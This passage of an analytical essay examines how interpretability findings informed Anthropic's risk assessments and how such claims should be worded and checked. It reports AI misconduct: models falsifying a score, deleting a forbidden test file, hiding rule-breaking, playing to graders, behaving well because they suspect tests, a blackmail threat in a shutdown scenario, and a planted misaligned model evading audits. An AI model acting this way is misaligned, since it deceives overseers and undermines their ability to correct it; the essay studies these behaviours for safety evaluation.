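Seven findings raised concern, three lowered it and one did both. Other people might classify some of them differently. For example, the finding about languages is partly reassuring, because it traced an unexplained problem to a fault that someone can correct. Even so, most of the findings raised concern.

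The reassuring findings may still matter more to a decision about release, because two of the three concern whether Anthropic can trust its tests in general, while most of the worrying ones concern a particular behaviour, such as falsifying a score. No finding in the table stopped a release. Anthropic did restrict access to Mythos Preview, but largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

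### What the findings added to ordinary testing

Interpretability was most useful when people could see a problem but not its cause, as when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as really being a speaker of the other language, often before anything in the prompt indicated this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found faulty data of this kind.

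In other cases, interpretability gave evidence about whether visible misconduct was a mistake. During its pre-release audit, Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the recorded score. According to Anthropic, the Jacobian lens listed "realistic" as the model decided to make the change and "manipulation" as it typed the false figures. A person reading the transcript would have known that the score was false, but not that the model's activations were associated with manipulation.

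Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally got around restrictions to finish a task and, in rare cases, hid what they had done. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use of the model, nearly all of them with early versions. When researchers examined the cover-ups, they found that features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active.

In one of these episodes, the model came across an answer it had been told not to look up, then made its own estimate look less certain than it was. No worrying features were active when it ran the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active during the cover-up. This supports the view that the cover-up was deliberate, though the model's written reasoning had already revealed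 much of it.

In another episode, when researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe code, the model often refused to continue. The feature may contribute to caution as well as misconduct, so activation of such features does not by itself indicate misconduct.

Interpretability tools can also give conflicting results. In a training exercise, Mythos Preview deleted a test file although its instructions forbade changing such files. Descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader at about a tenth of the tokens, but the sparse autoencoder had no active feature for one. Anthropic was inclined to believe the descriptions because there were so many, and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That is plausible, but if the autoencoder can miss a grader for this reason, it is less reassuring when it shows no features for other dangers.

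Anthropic searched on a much larger scale with Mythos 5, running probes on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. An AI investigator with a natural language autoencoder then examined worrying transcripts for mismatches between the model's activations and its stated reasoning. In one, the model described an image it hadn't received, while the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned fabrication. In another, the model abandoned a thorough search after one step. The descriptions mentioned running out of tokens, although the model had 2.43 million left. Anthropic warned that a description alone shows an association rather than a line of reasoning.

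A more general problem concerned the training of Mythos 5. A model that learns to please its grader may make its work look good instead of doing it well. In some coding exercises, descriptions of the model's activations often mentioned a grader, though the model almost never wrote about one. Most of these descriptions only noted that a grader existed, but some suggested that the model was choosing its actions to satisfy one.

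Anthropic made no changes to the training process in direct response, and gave reasons for thinking the problem was limited. The more exploitative reasoning appeared almost entirely in exercises whose graders the company classed as at high risk of exploitation. There, it seemed mainly to affect superficial habits, such as how much the model stressed that it was following instructions. Investigating how much the problem mattered was better than simply declaring it tolerable. However, the researchers studied a different version of the model, and Anthropic acknowledged that results for the released version might differ significantly.

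### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in deployment. Researchers can search a model's replies for mentions of testing, but they need another method to detect unstated recognition.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so, using seven alignment and nine capability evaluations. They flagged a transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions of its activations referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. They flagged only 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

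The measure also fell or stayed level when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, as it should if it tracks suspicion. It is useful for comparing tests, but a result of 20% doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

Anthropic reported unstated suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests of Mythos Preview. It considered this rate low enough that, with its other evidence, it had a "reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior", but it didn't say what rate would have been too high.

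The rate at which the model suspected it was being tested depends heavily on the unit counted. Only 7.6% of its individual turns showed suspicion, stated or not, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Unstated suspicion appeared in about 29% of conversations and in more than half of complete investigations, each of which could include dozens of conversations. However, some of those investigations ended with the investigator talking openly about testing. Anthropic did not use the most flattering figure, 7.6%, in its summary.

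An average also obscures differences between tests. The model suspected it was being tested particularly often when it faced being shut down, had a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes situation, or discovered something unethical or dangerous. These tests are important for anyone worried about losing control of AI. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores on these scenarios and on others, but a model could also score well by behaving well because it suspected a test.

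In real coding sessions, only 7 of about 2,700 turns showed suspicion. This suggests that the method raises few false alarms and that the model's activations differ between tests and ordinary work. A model would need some difference of this kind to behave well only in tests. The comparison isn't quite fair, because routine coding is less dramatic than the tests, and Anthropic noted that suspicion might be more common in higher-stakes real work.

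The best evidence that suspicion of being tested can change behaviour comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a blackmail test, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail, but the Jacobian lens listed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When researchers switched off the patterns for these and related words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic called this concerning and took it to suggest that the model had behaved well partly because it knew it was being evaluated.

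The test used one contrived scenario, and switching off several patterns may have affected more than the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Still, Sonnet 4.5's clean record on the test is no longer good evidence of how it would behave if it believed the situation was real.

Anthropic tried to reduce Mythos Preview's suspicion that it was being tested, across a wide range of tests. Researchers recorded the model's activations on prompts in which an AI agent recognises a test and on matched prompts in which it doesn't. They used the difference to find a direction associated with suspicion, then pushed the model's activations the opposite way while it took the tests. They did the same for two related ideas, being monitored and behaving differently when unobserved, and used unrelated directions as a control.

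With its suspicion weakened, the model became more likely to cooperate with misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. It still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without any intervention. These results are moderately reassuring, but Anthropic tested an early version of the model and could intervene only weakly before its replies began to degrade, so some suspicion may have remained.

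The same kind of test produced a larger increase in deception in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. In Mythos 5, Anthropic found no dramatic changes and concluded that the model's suspicion that it was being tested was unlikely to be hiding severe misbehaviour in the kinds of settings Anthropic tests.

But the problem may be growing. Mythos 5 was somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it might be in a test, and Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. If models come to suspect most tests, developers will depend more on methods that reduce this suspicion, and will have a greater need to know whether those methods work.

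### The role of interpretability in risk reports

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk that Mythos Preview would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company considered the model its best aligned so far but also its most capable, and compared it to an experienced mountain guide who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

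The rating depends on whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether Anthropic's safeguards would stop it. Interpretability serves only as supporting evidence, mainly on the first question. Anthropic argued that dangerous goals in earlier models would have produced warning signs, then added that it was "further reassured" by its limited interpretability work on recent models. It then described six ways Mythos Preview might cause serious harm and listed the factors that reduce each risk, such as monitoring and computer security. None of these factors is an interpretability check, although the alignment audit behind some of them included interpretability.

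Interpretability had a larger role in dealing with evaluation awareness. Anthropic relied mainly on records of real use by its own staff, in which the model had no test to recognise. As a secondary check, it weakened the model's suspicion that it was being tested, to see how it behaved in extreme situations that rarely arise in ordinary use. The company acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that weakening this suspicion would reliably expose a model that misbehaved only when it thought a situation was real. It also had not used the method in its most realistic tests.

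The rating would probably have been the same without the interpretability findings, so there is little sign that they gave Anthropic much false confidence in this case. The reassurance is harder to justify for extreme situations, where real use provides little evidence and nobody knows how often the method fails.

By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. However, the summary of the June card for Mythos 5 had already used the word "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, so its stated reason was evidence about behaviour rather than model internals.

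### Bad news and second-order comfort

Defenders of interpretability can say that the field is a poor tool for reassuring people because most of its published findings are unwelcome. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks companies do the research only for publicity, since Anthropic could have kept quiet about the blackmail result and most people would never have known.

However, the proportion of bad news reflects where the researchers looked more than whether their work makes people too confident. For Mythos 5, Anthropic told its AI investigator to look for mismatches between the model's activations and its stated reasoning, and gave it transcripts already chosen as worrying. A search like that will turn up mostly bad news even if the model usually behaves well.

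Bad news can also reassure people by making them trust the inspection that uncovered it. Someone who reads that a company detected unstated reasoning about a grader inside its model may conclude that the company would have detected anything worse.

Such confidence isn't foolish, because finding a subtle fault is some evidence of a sensitive tool. But the number of faults found doesn't show how many remain. Suppose an inspection has the same chance, *s*, of detecting each fault, and finds *n* of them. The expected number it missed is about

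*n*(1 − *s*) / *s*.

An audit that finds four faults has probably missed one if its sensitivity is 0.8, but 16 if its sensitivity is 0.2. The same four findings should reassure a reader in the first case and alarm them in the second, and nobody knows how sensitive interpretability tools are to natural faults. The calculation also assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, whereas those that remain are likely to be harder.

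Anthropic learned with Mythos Preview that an inspection can expose real faults and still miss worse ones. The company delayed wide use of the model as an agent by its staff for 24 hours while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen kinds of check. They found that the model sometimes invented steps in its work and had become better at carrying out hidden tasks without being caught. They found no evidence of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead.

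The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed these early versions to its staff. It blamed the short time limit and the difficulty of simulating very long tasks, among other things.

In this documented case, a developer was more confident than it should have been, but interpretability was only one part of the review, so the case doesn't show that interpretability caused the mistake. The review also didn't lead Anthropic to take more risk than before, because staff had been able to use earlier models without any such delay. The case for blaming second-order comfort would be stronger if there were evidence that the faults exposed in those 24 hours had persuaded managers that the checks were thorough.

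Success in earlier tests can be misleading too. Anthropic has tested its alignment audits on deliberately misaligned models in four major exercises. The audits succeeded in the first three but missed the model in the latest, which misbehaved only after several sessions that shared a memory file. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of the model's actions caught the harmful behaviour, which is a reason to keep both audits and monitoring.

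None of this shows how often customers or officials are reassured by learning that faults were found in a model. Researchers could give one group a system card that lists the faults found inside a model, give another group the same card without the list, and ask both how likely the model is to have a serious fault that nobody has found. If they used models with planted faults, they could also check which group's estimates were more accurate.

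### What companies choose to publish

A company decides which findings the public sees. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its risk assessment because they might help people misuse the model or were commercially sensitive. Its technical staff can read those passages, and it said some outside reviewers could too. This gives the company's critics some protection against a misleading summary, but only if the reviewers are free to object in public.

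A company could make itself look both honest and competent by publishing the faults it had already dealt with and leaving out those it couldn't explain or fix. The most severe incidents that Anthropic reported with Mythos Preview all involved early versions, which is consistent with this kind of selection, but equally consistent with the company having published everything and its later training having worked. Anthropic also published findings that don't fit the pattern, such as the blackmail result and the grader reasoning that led to no direct change in training.

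Every finding in the table comes from Anthropic, so the table can't be used to rank companies or to tell whether interpretability has raised or lowered concern at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A developer that published no interpretability findings would have an empty table, and a reader who counted worrying findings might think its models were safer.

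## How interpretability claims should be worded and qualified

Most people learn about an interpretability finding from whoever made it, so their understanding depends heavily on how that person words it. Critics and supporters of the field have proposed rules for wording these claims. The rules are mostly ordinary scientific practice, but each guards against a mistake that interpretability researchers have made.

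### What a claim should include

A claim should name the model, the layer and the inputs, because a tool can find something at one layer and miss it at another. It should also make clear whether the researcher is describing a model, predicting its behaviour or explaining what causes it, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. People use "understanding" for at least six claims, and a reader can't judge the evidence without knowing which claim it is meant to support.

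Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that explanations of a network should be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would prove them wrong. The claim that a model has a feature for honesty is hard to refute, but it becomes much easier to refute if it includes a prediction, such as that suppressing the feature will double the rate of false answers to new questions.

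Researchers should also say how they chose their examples and what they tried first. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to discover features without human guidance. But in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), an annotated comic song about the field's feuds, Christopher Potts of Stanford University says researchers have intuitions about which features should appear, and when those don't, they adjust the set-up and try again. The published features may then reflect the researchers' expectations more than readers realise.

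One protection against false confidence is to write down a prediction before running the experiment. Mayner, at the interpretability company Goodfire, did this in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, which compares ways to group small pieces of a network into working mechanisms. He registered in advance that he expected a measure called Fisher cosine to do best. It did worse than functioning coactivation, and the paper's title reports that result.

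Some researchers in the field support Casper's demand that new methods be compared with simpler ones. Potts cites Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply because Anthropic had strengthened the features related to it. Anthropic did not compare this with simply telling the model to talk about the bridge. Potts and his colleagues later built a benchmark, AxBench, on which no method that altered a model's internals beat simple instructions at the basic task. Other researchers replied that sparse autoencoders could outperform simple methods, and both sides could use the benchmark to test their claims. Potts says that his group built it in a few months on a very small budget, so cost should not stop a large company from doing similar work.

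*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that such comparisons are unfair. Examining a model's internals takes a lot of work, and researchers who do it have to compete against methods that skip it. The research that survives is therefore whatever beats the simpler method, which may not be the research that explains most. This is a reasonable objection to using comparisons to decide which research to support. But a company that tells the public its model is safer because researchers looked inside should still make the comparison, because it is making a claim about what looking inside added.

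Researchers can also compare their results with those from a random network, where there is nothing to explain. Potts thinks testing findings on new cases is the best protection against spurious ones, because the structure that researchers find in random networks doesn't carry over. But he acknowledges that such tests have limits, since other researchers have proved that sufficiently powerful methods can find arbitrary structure in a network.

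### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a more general remedy, which is to treat an explanation like the result of a clinical trial. It is an estimate from limited data, and it needs a margin of error. Researchers first make three choices: which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation to consider, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation *e* is then

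*L*(*e*) = average of *D*(the model's true answer to *q*, the answer *e* gives to *q*), over all the questions *q*,

where *D* is 0 if the two answers agree and larger the more they differ.

In the earlier example, a network has two pathways, A and B, and either is enough to make it flatter the user. Researchers could ask what the network does with each combination of pathways switched on.

| Pathways switched on | What the network does | Prediction of "A causes it" | Prediction of "either is enough" |
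|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Flatters | Flatters | Flatters |
| A only | Flatters | Flatters | Flatters |
| B only | Flatters | Doesn't flatter | Flatters |
| Neither | Doesn't flatter | Doesn't flatter | Doesn't flatter |

If *D* is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, "A causes it" has an error of 0.25 and "either is enough" has an error of 0. Researchers who never tried B on its own would find an error of 0 for both explanations, and they should report both, not just the one they happened to think of. Leaving out an awkward test never breaks such a tie and can only make more explanations look equally good.

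Researchers should also repeat the analysis with different samples of text and different settings, and report how much the results vary. If even the best explanation has a high error, none of the kinds of explanation they considered fits the model well.

Useful controls don't always require much compute. Shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations, for example, doesn't require retraining the model, and 20 random comparisons can be enough for a basic test. The probability that the real model would score higher than all 20 by chance is 1 in 21, just under the usual 5% threshold.

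Researchers using the method can still choose questions that favour their own explanation, but they have to disclose the choice. They also can't use the method to infer a detection rate for natural lies from one for planted lies, however precise.

### DeepMind's published failures

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that rebuilt activations more accurately. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges that the team couldn't say what this improvement meant, or how small the error had to be before the tool was useful. The team learned far more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they generally didn't.

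Failures like these are expensive to rediscover. Potts estimates that training Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders, would cost $210,000 to $350,000 in computing power. Readers also overrate a method if they hear only about its successes.

The team led by Neel Nanda stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and adopted what it calls a pragmatic approach. Researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal, try the simplest methods first, and develop complicated ones only if those fail. The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers weakened that recognition by adjusting the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic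 Interpretability*, Nanda pointed out that this simple adjustment had worked better than more complex methods.

DeepMind's post attributes successes of this kind to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding", wording that other developers could copy. One commenter thanked Nanda because "most people pivot quietly". Another thought the approach would steer researchers away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of full understanding while admitting that it "might not even be possible". The two camps disagree about what to attempt, but neither tells the public that current tools are enough.

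### Two supporters who hedge

Nanda once hoped that interpretability could provide highly reliable protection against deceptive AI. He now considers it one layer of defence among several, alongside methods such as testing behaviour and monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to the summary of his July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he thinks picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", as long as other techniques fill the gaps. Taken literally, those figures mean interpretability would still miss about 19%.

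Potts advises judging interpretability "claim by claim". He was addressing people who dismiss the whole field, and reminded them that neural networks were once ridiculed too. The advice applies equally to enthusiasts, because a tool that helped explain how a model rhymes may be useless for detecting sabotage. Potts also said that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, in the near term he would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave, supported by analysis of its activations.

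### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose a company announces, "We looked inside our model and confirmed that it does not deceive users." The claim rests on a probe for deception. Rewording it honestly takes several steps.

1. *Say what the researchers observed.* "A probe for deception found no lies in our model's conversations with users."
2. *Name the model, layer and inputs, and say how you chose them.* "We ran the probe on layer 40 of the March version, using 10,000 English conversations drawn at random from one week. It flagged 100 of them, and our reviewers found no lies in those."
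3. *Give the error rates, with a margin.* "We tested the probe on 500 lies that we had instructed the model to tell. It detected 450, or 90% (95% confidence interval: 87% to 92%). It also flagged 1% of honest conversations."
4. *Compare it with something simpler and something random.* "Another language model, which read only the text, detected 440 of the 500 lies. A probe trained on a randomised copy of our model detected 60."
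5. *Disclose the other attempts.* "We tried eight layers and chose layer 40 using a separate set of lies."
6. *Give the main rival explanation.* "The probe may be detecting our instruction to lie, not the lie itself."
7. *State what the result doesn't show.* "We don't know how often the probe would detect a lie that nobody had asked for, or one told in another language."

The third step shows that the 100 flagged conversations are what false alarms alone would produce. The fourth shows that looking inside the model added very little. If real lies were as easy to detect as the planted ones, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in 3,000 contained a lie, but the last two steps give good reasons to doubt that real lies are that easy to detect.

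A launch page won't have room for all seven steps. A short version might read, "A probe found no lies in 10,000 conversations, but we don't know how often it misses unprompted lies." The main limitation is in the same sentence as the reassuring result, so a journalist who quotes one will probably quote the other.

### What happened to Cammarata's qualifications

In October 2026 a long essay showed how quickly readers can drop a claim's qualifications. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that networks are much more legible than most researchers believe. Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, thinks researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. For instance, a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, apparently because it detected a V shape common to both. He thinks most neurons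 have one main function, from which others can develop during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. He called the essay an informal "working hypothesis". His most striking result, that 99% to 100% of neurons were easy to interpret, applies only to the last layer of an early image-recognition model that he had retrained with an improved design.

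Cammarata preliminarily estimated that in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, roughly 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A footnote explains that these figures depend on the cutoff below which researchers ignore activations and on what counts as one job. Cammarata didn't think a single score was very important, but early reviewers had felt "unanchored" when he removed it.

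However, the title has no qualification, and according to the summary beneath it, researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 went further in its headline, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, announcing that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. This turned a result about one layer of an image model into a claim about AI in general.

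*Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reported praise from OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and quoted an OpenAI researcher who called the essay a "major moment in scientific history". It said AI leaders hoped the essay might offer a way of "solving" alignment, but added that everything depended on whether Cammarata was correct. *AI's black box may not be so black after all* (van Rooyen, 2026) qualified its headline with "may" and reported that South African experts called the findings unverified.

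MIT Technology Review asked other researchers about the essay, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their answers. Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He and his colleagues planned to publish technical results on modern language models soon.

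The English-language reports kept the warning that this was one researcher's unconfirmed claim. The Chinese headline omitted both that warning and the scope of the 99% figure. The scope would have been harder to omit if "in one layer of an image model" had always appeared beside the figure in the essay.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% may not conflict, because they seem to measure different things. Someone could know the job titles of 90% of a company's employees and still have no idea what it was planning. Neither number is an estimate of how often an inspection would catch a dangerous model.

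### Who should check

Peer review can catch missing comparisons and exaggerated titles, but reviewers can rarely repeat an experiment on a company's private model. Peer review is also slow, while Cammarata's essay reached newspapers within days. Inviting outside commentaries, as Anthropic did for the Jacobian lens, is faster, but a company that chooses its own commentators can avoid the harshest ones.

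In 2026, AI companies began letting in outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff from the nonprofit METR would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

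An assessor inside the company can find out how many layers the researchers tried before choosing one, which could solve a problem that peer reviewers face. But the assessor might not be able to check this if the agreed scope of the assessment leaves out the company's own interpretability claims, and a delay could mean that a correction arrives after a launch.

Goodfire has a further conflict of interest. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* describes it as a company developing techniques to understand, audit and edit neural networks, so it benefits if people believe that looking inside a model works, whether or not an audit finds a fault. The field is also small, and assessors may have to judge people they work with. Goodfire and Anthropic, for example, jointly organised the 2025 meeting for which Potts wrote his essay.

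None of this disqualifies Goodfire, which has expertise few other organisations can offer, and Mayner's title suggests its staff are willing to report when their predictions fail. But someone who doesn't sell the tool should estimate how often it misses a defect. METR, for example, could give Goodfire a set of models, some with planted defects, and publish the results.

### The case against heavy hedging

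Too much hedging can hide real progress. Potts thinks interpretability researchers fret about their methods more than people in any other area of AI. He compares them with researchers who work on the later stages of training. Some of those researchers' supposed breakthroughs reportedly came from test questions leaking into the training data, but they didn't declare a crisis and went on making progress. Potts would like every area of AI to be more introspective, but he doesn't accept that interpretability is in worse shape than the rest.

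Readers can also overreact to published failures. When insiders began to criticise sparse autoencoders, many people abandoned them. Potts compares this to deciding that carpentry is useless after learning that a jigsaw is only good for cutting irregular curves. He says that DeepMind's account of its change of direction made many people he knows more sceptical of the whole field, although DeepMind had not argued for that conclusion. Reports of failures should therefore state their scope as clearly as reports of successes.

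Strict rules can also stifle new ideas. Chris Olah and his colleague Adam Jermyn have argued that a field still working out its goals needs room to explore without fixed benchmarks. Potts sympathises, but warns that without benchmarks, attention goes to groups that are already famous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. That is sensible as long as companies don't later use exploratory results to justify releasing a model.

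Caveats can become a formality too. "Our methods are imperfect" is true of every paper in the field, so readers learn to skip it, and a company can add it to any announcement without disclosing a specific weakness. A specific caveat, such as "The probe missed 19 of 20 lies in Spanish", is more useful because a Spanish hospital would know from it not to rely on the probe.

The right amount of caution also depends on how a finding will be used. If a model's activations suggest that it is sabotaging its developer's work, the researchers should tell someone that day, before running any random comparisons. A false alarm might delay the company by a few days, whereas false reassurance could lead it to release a dangerous model. A company that required all seven steps before considering such a warning would be using good scientific practice as an excuse to ignore it.
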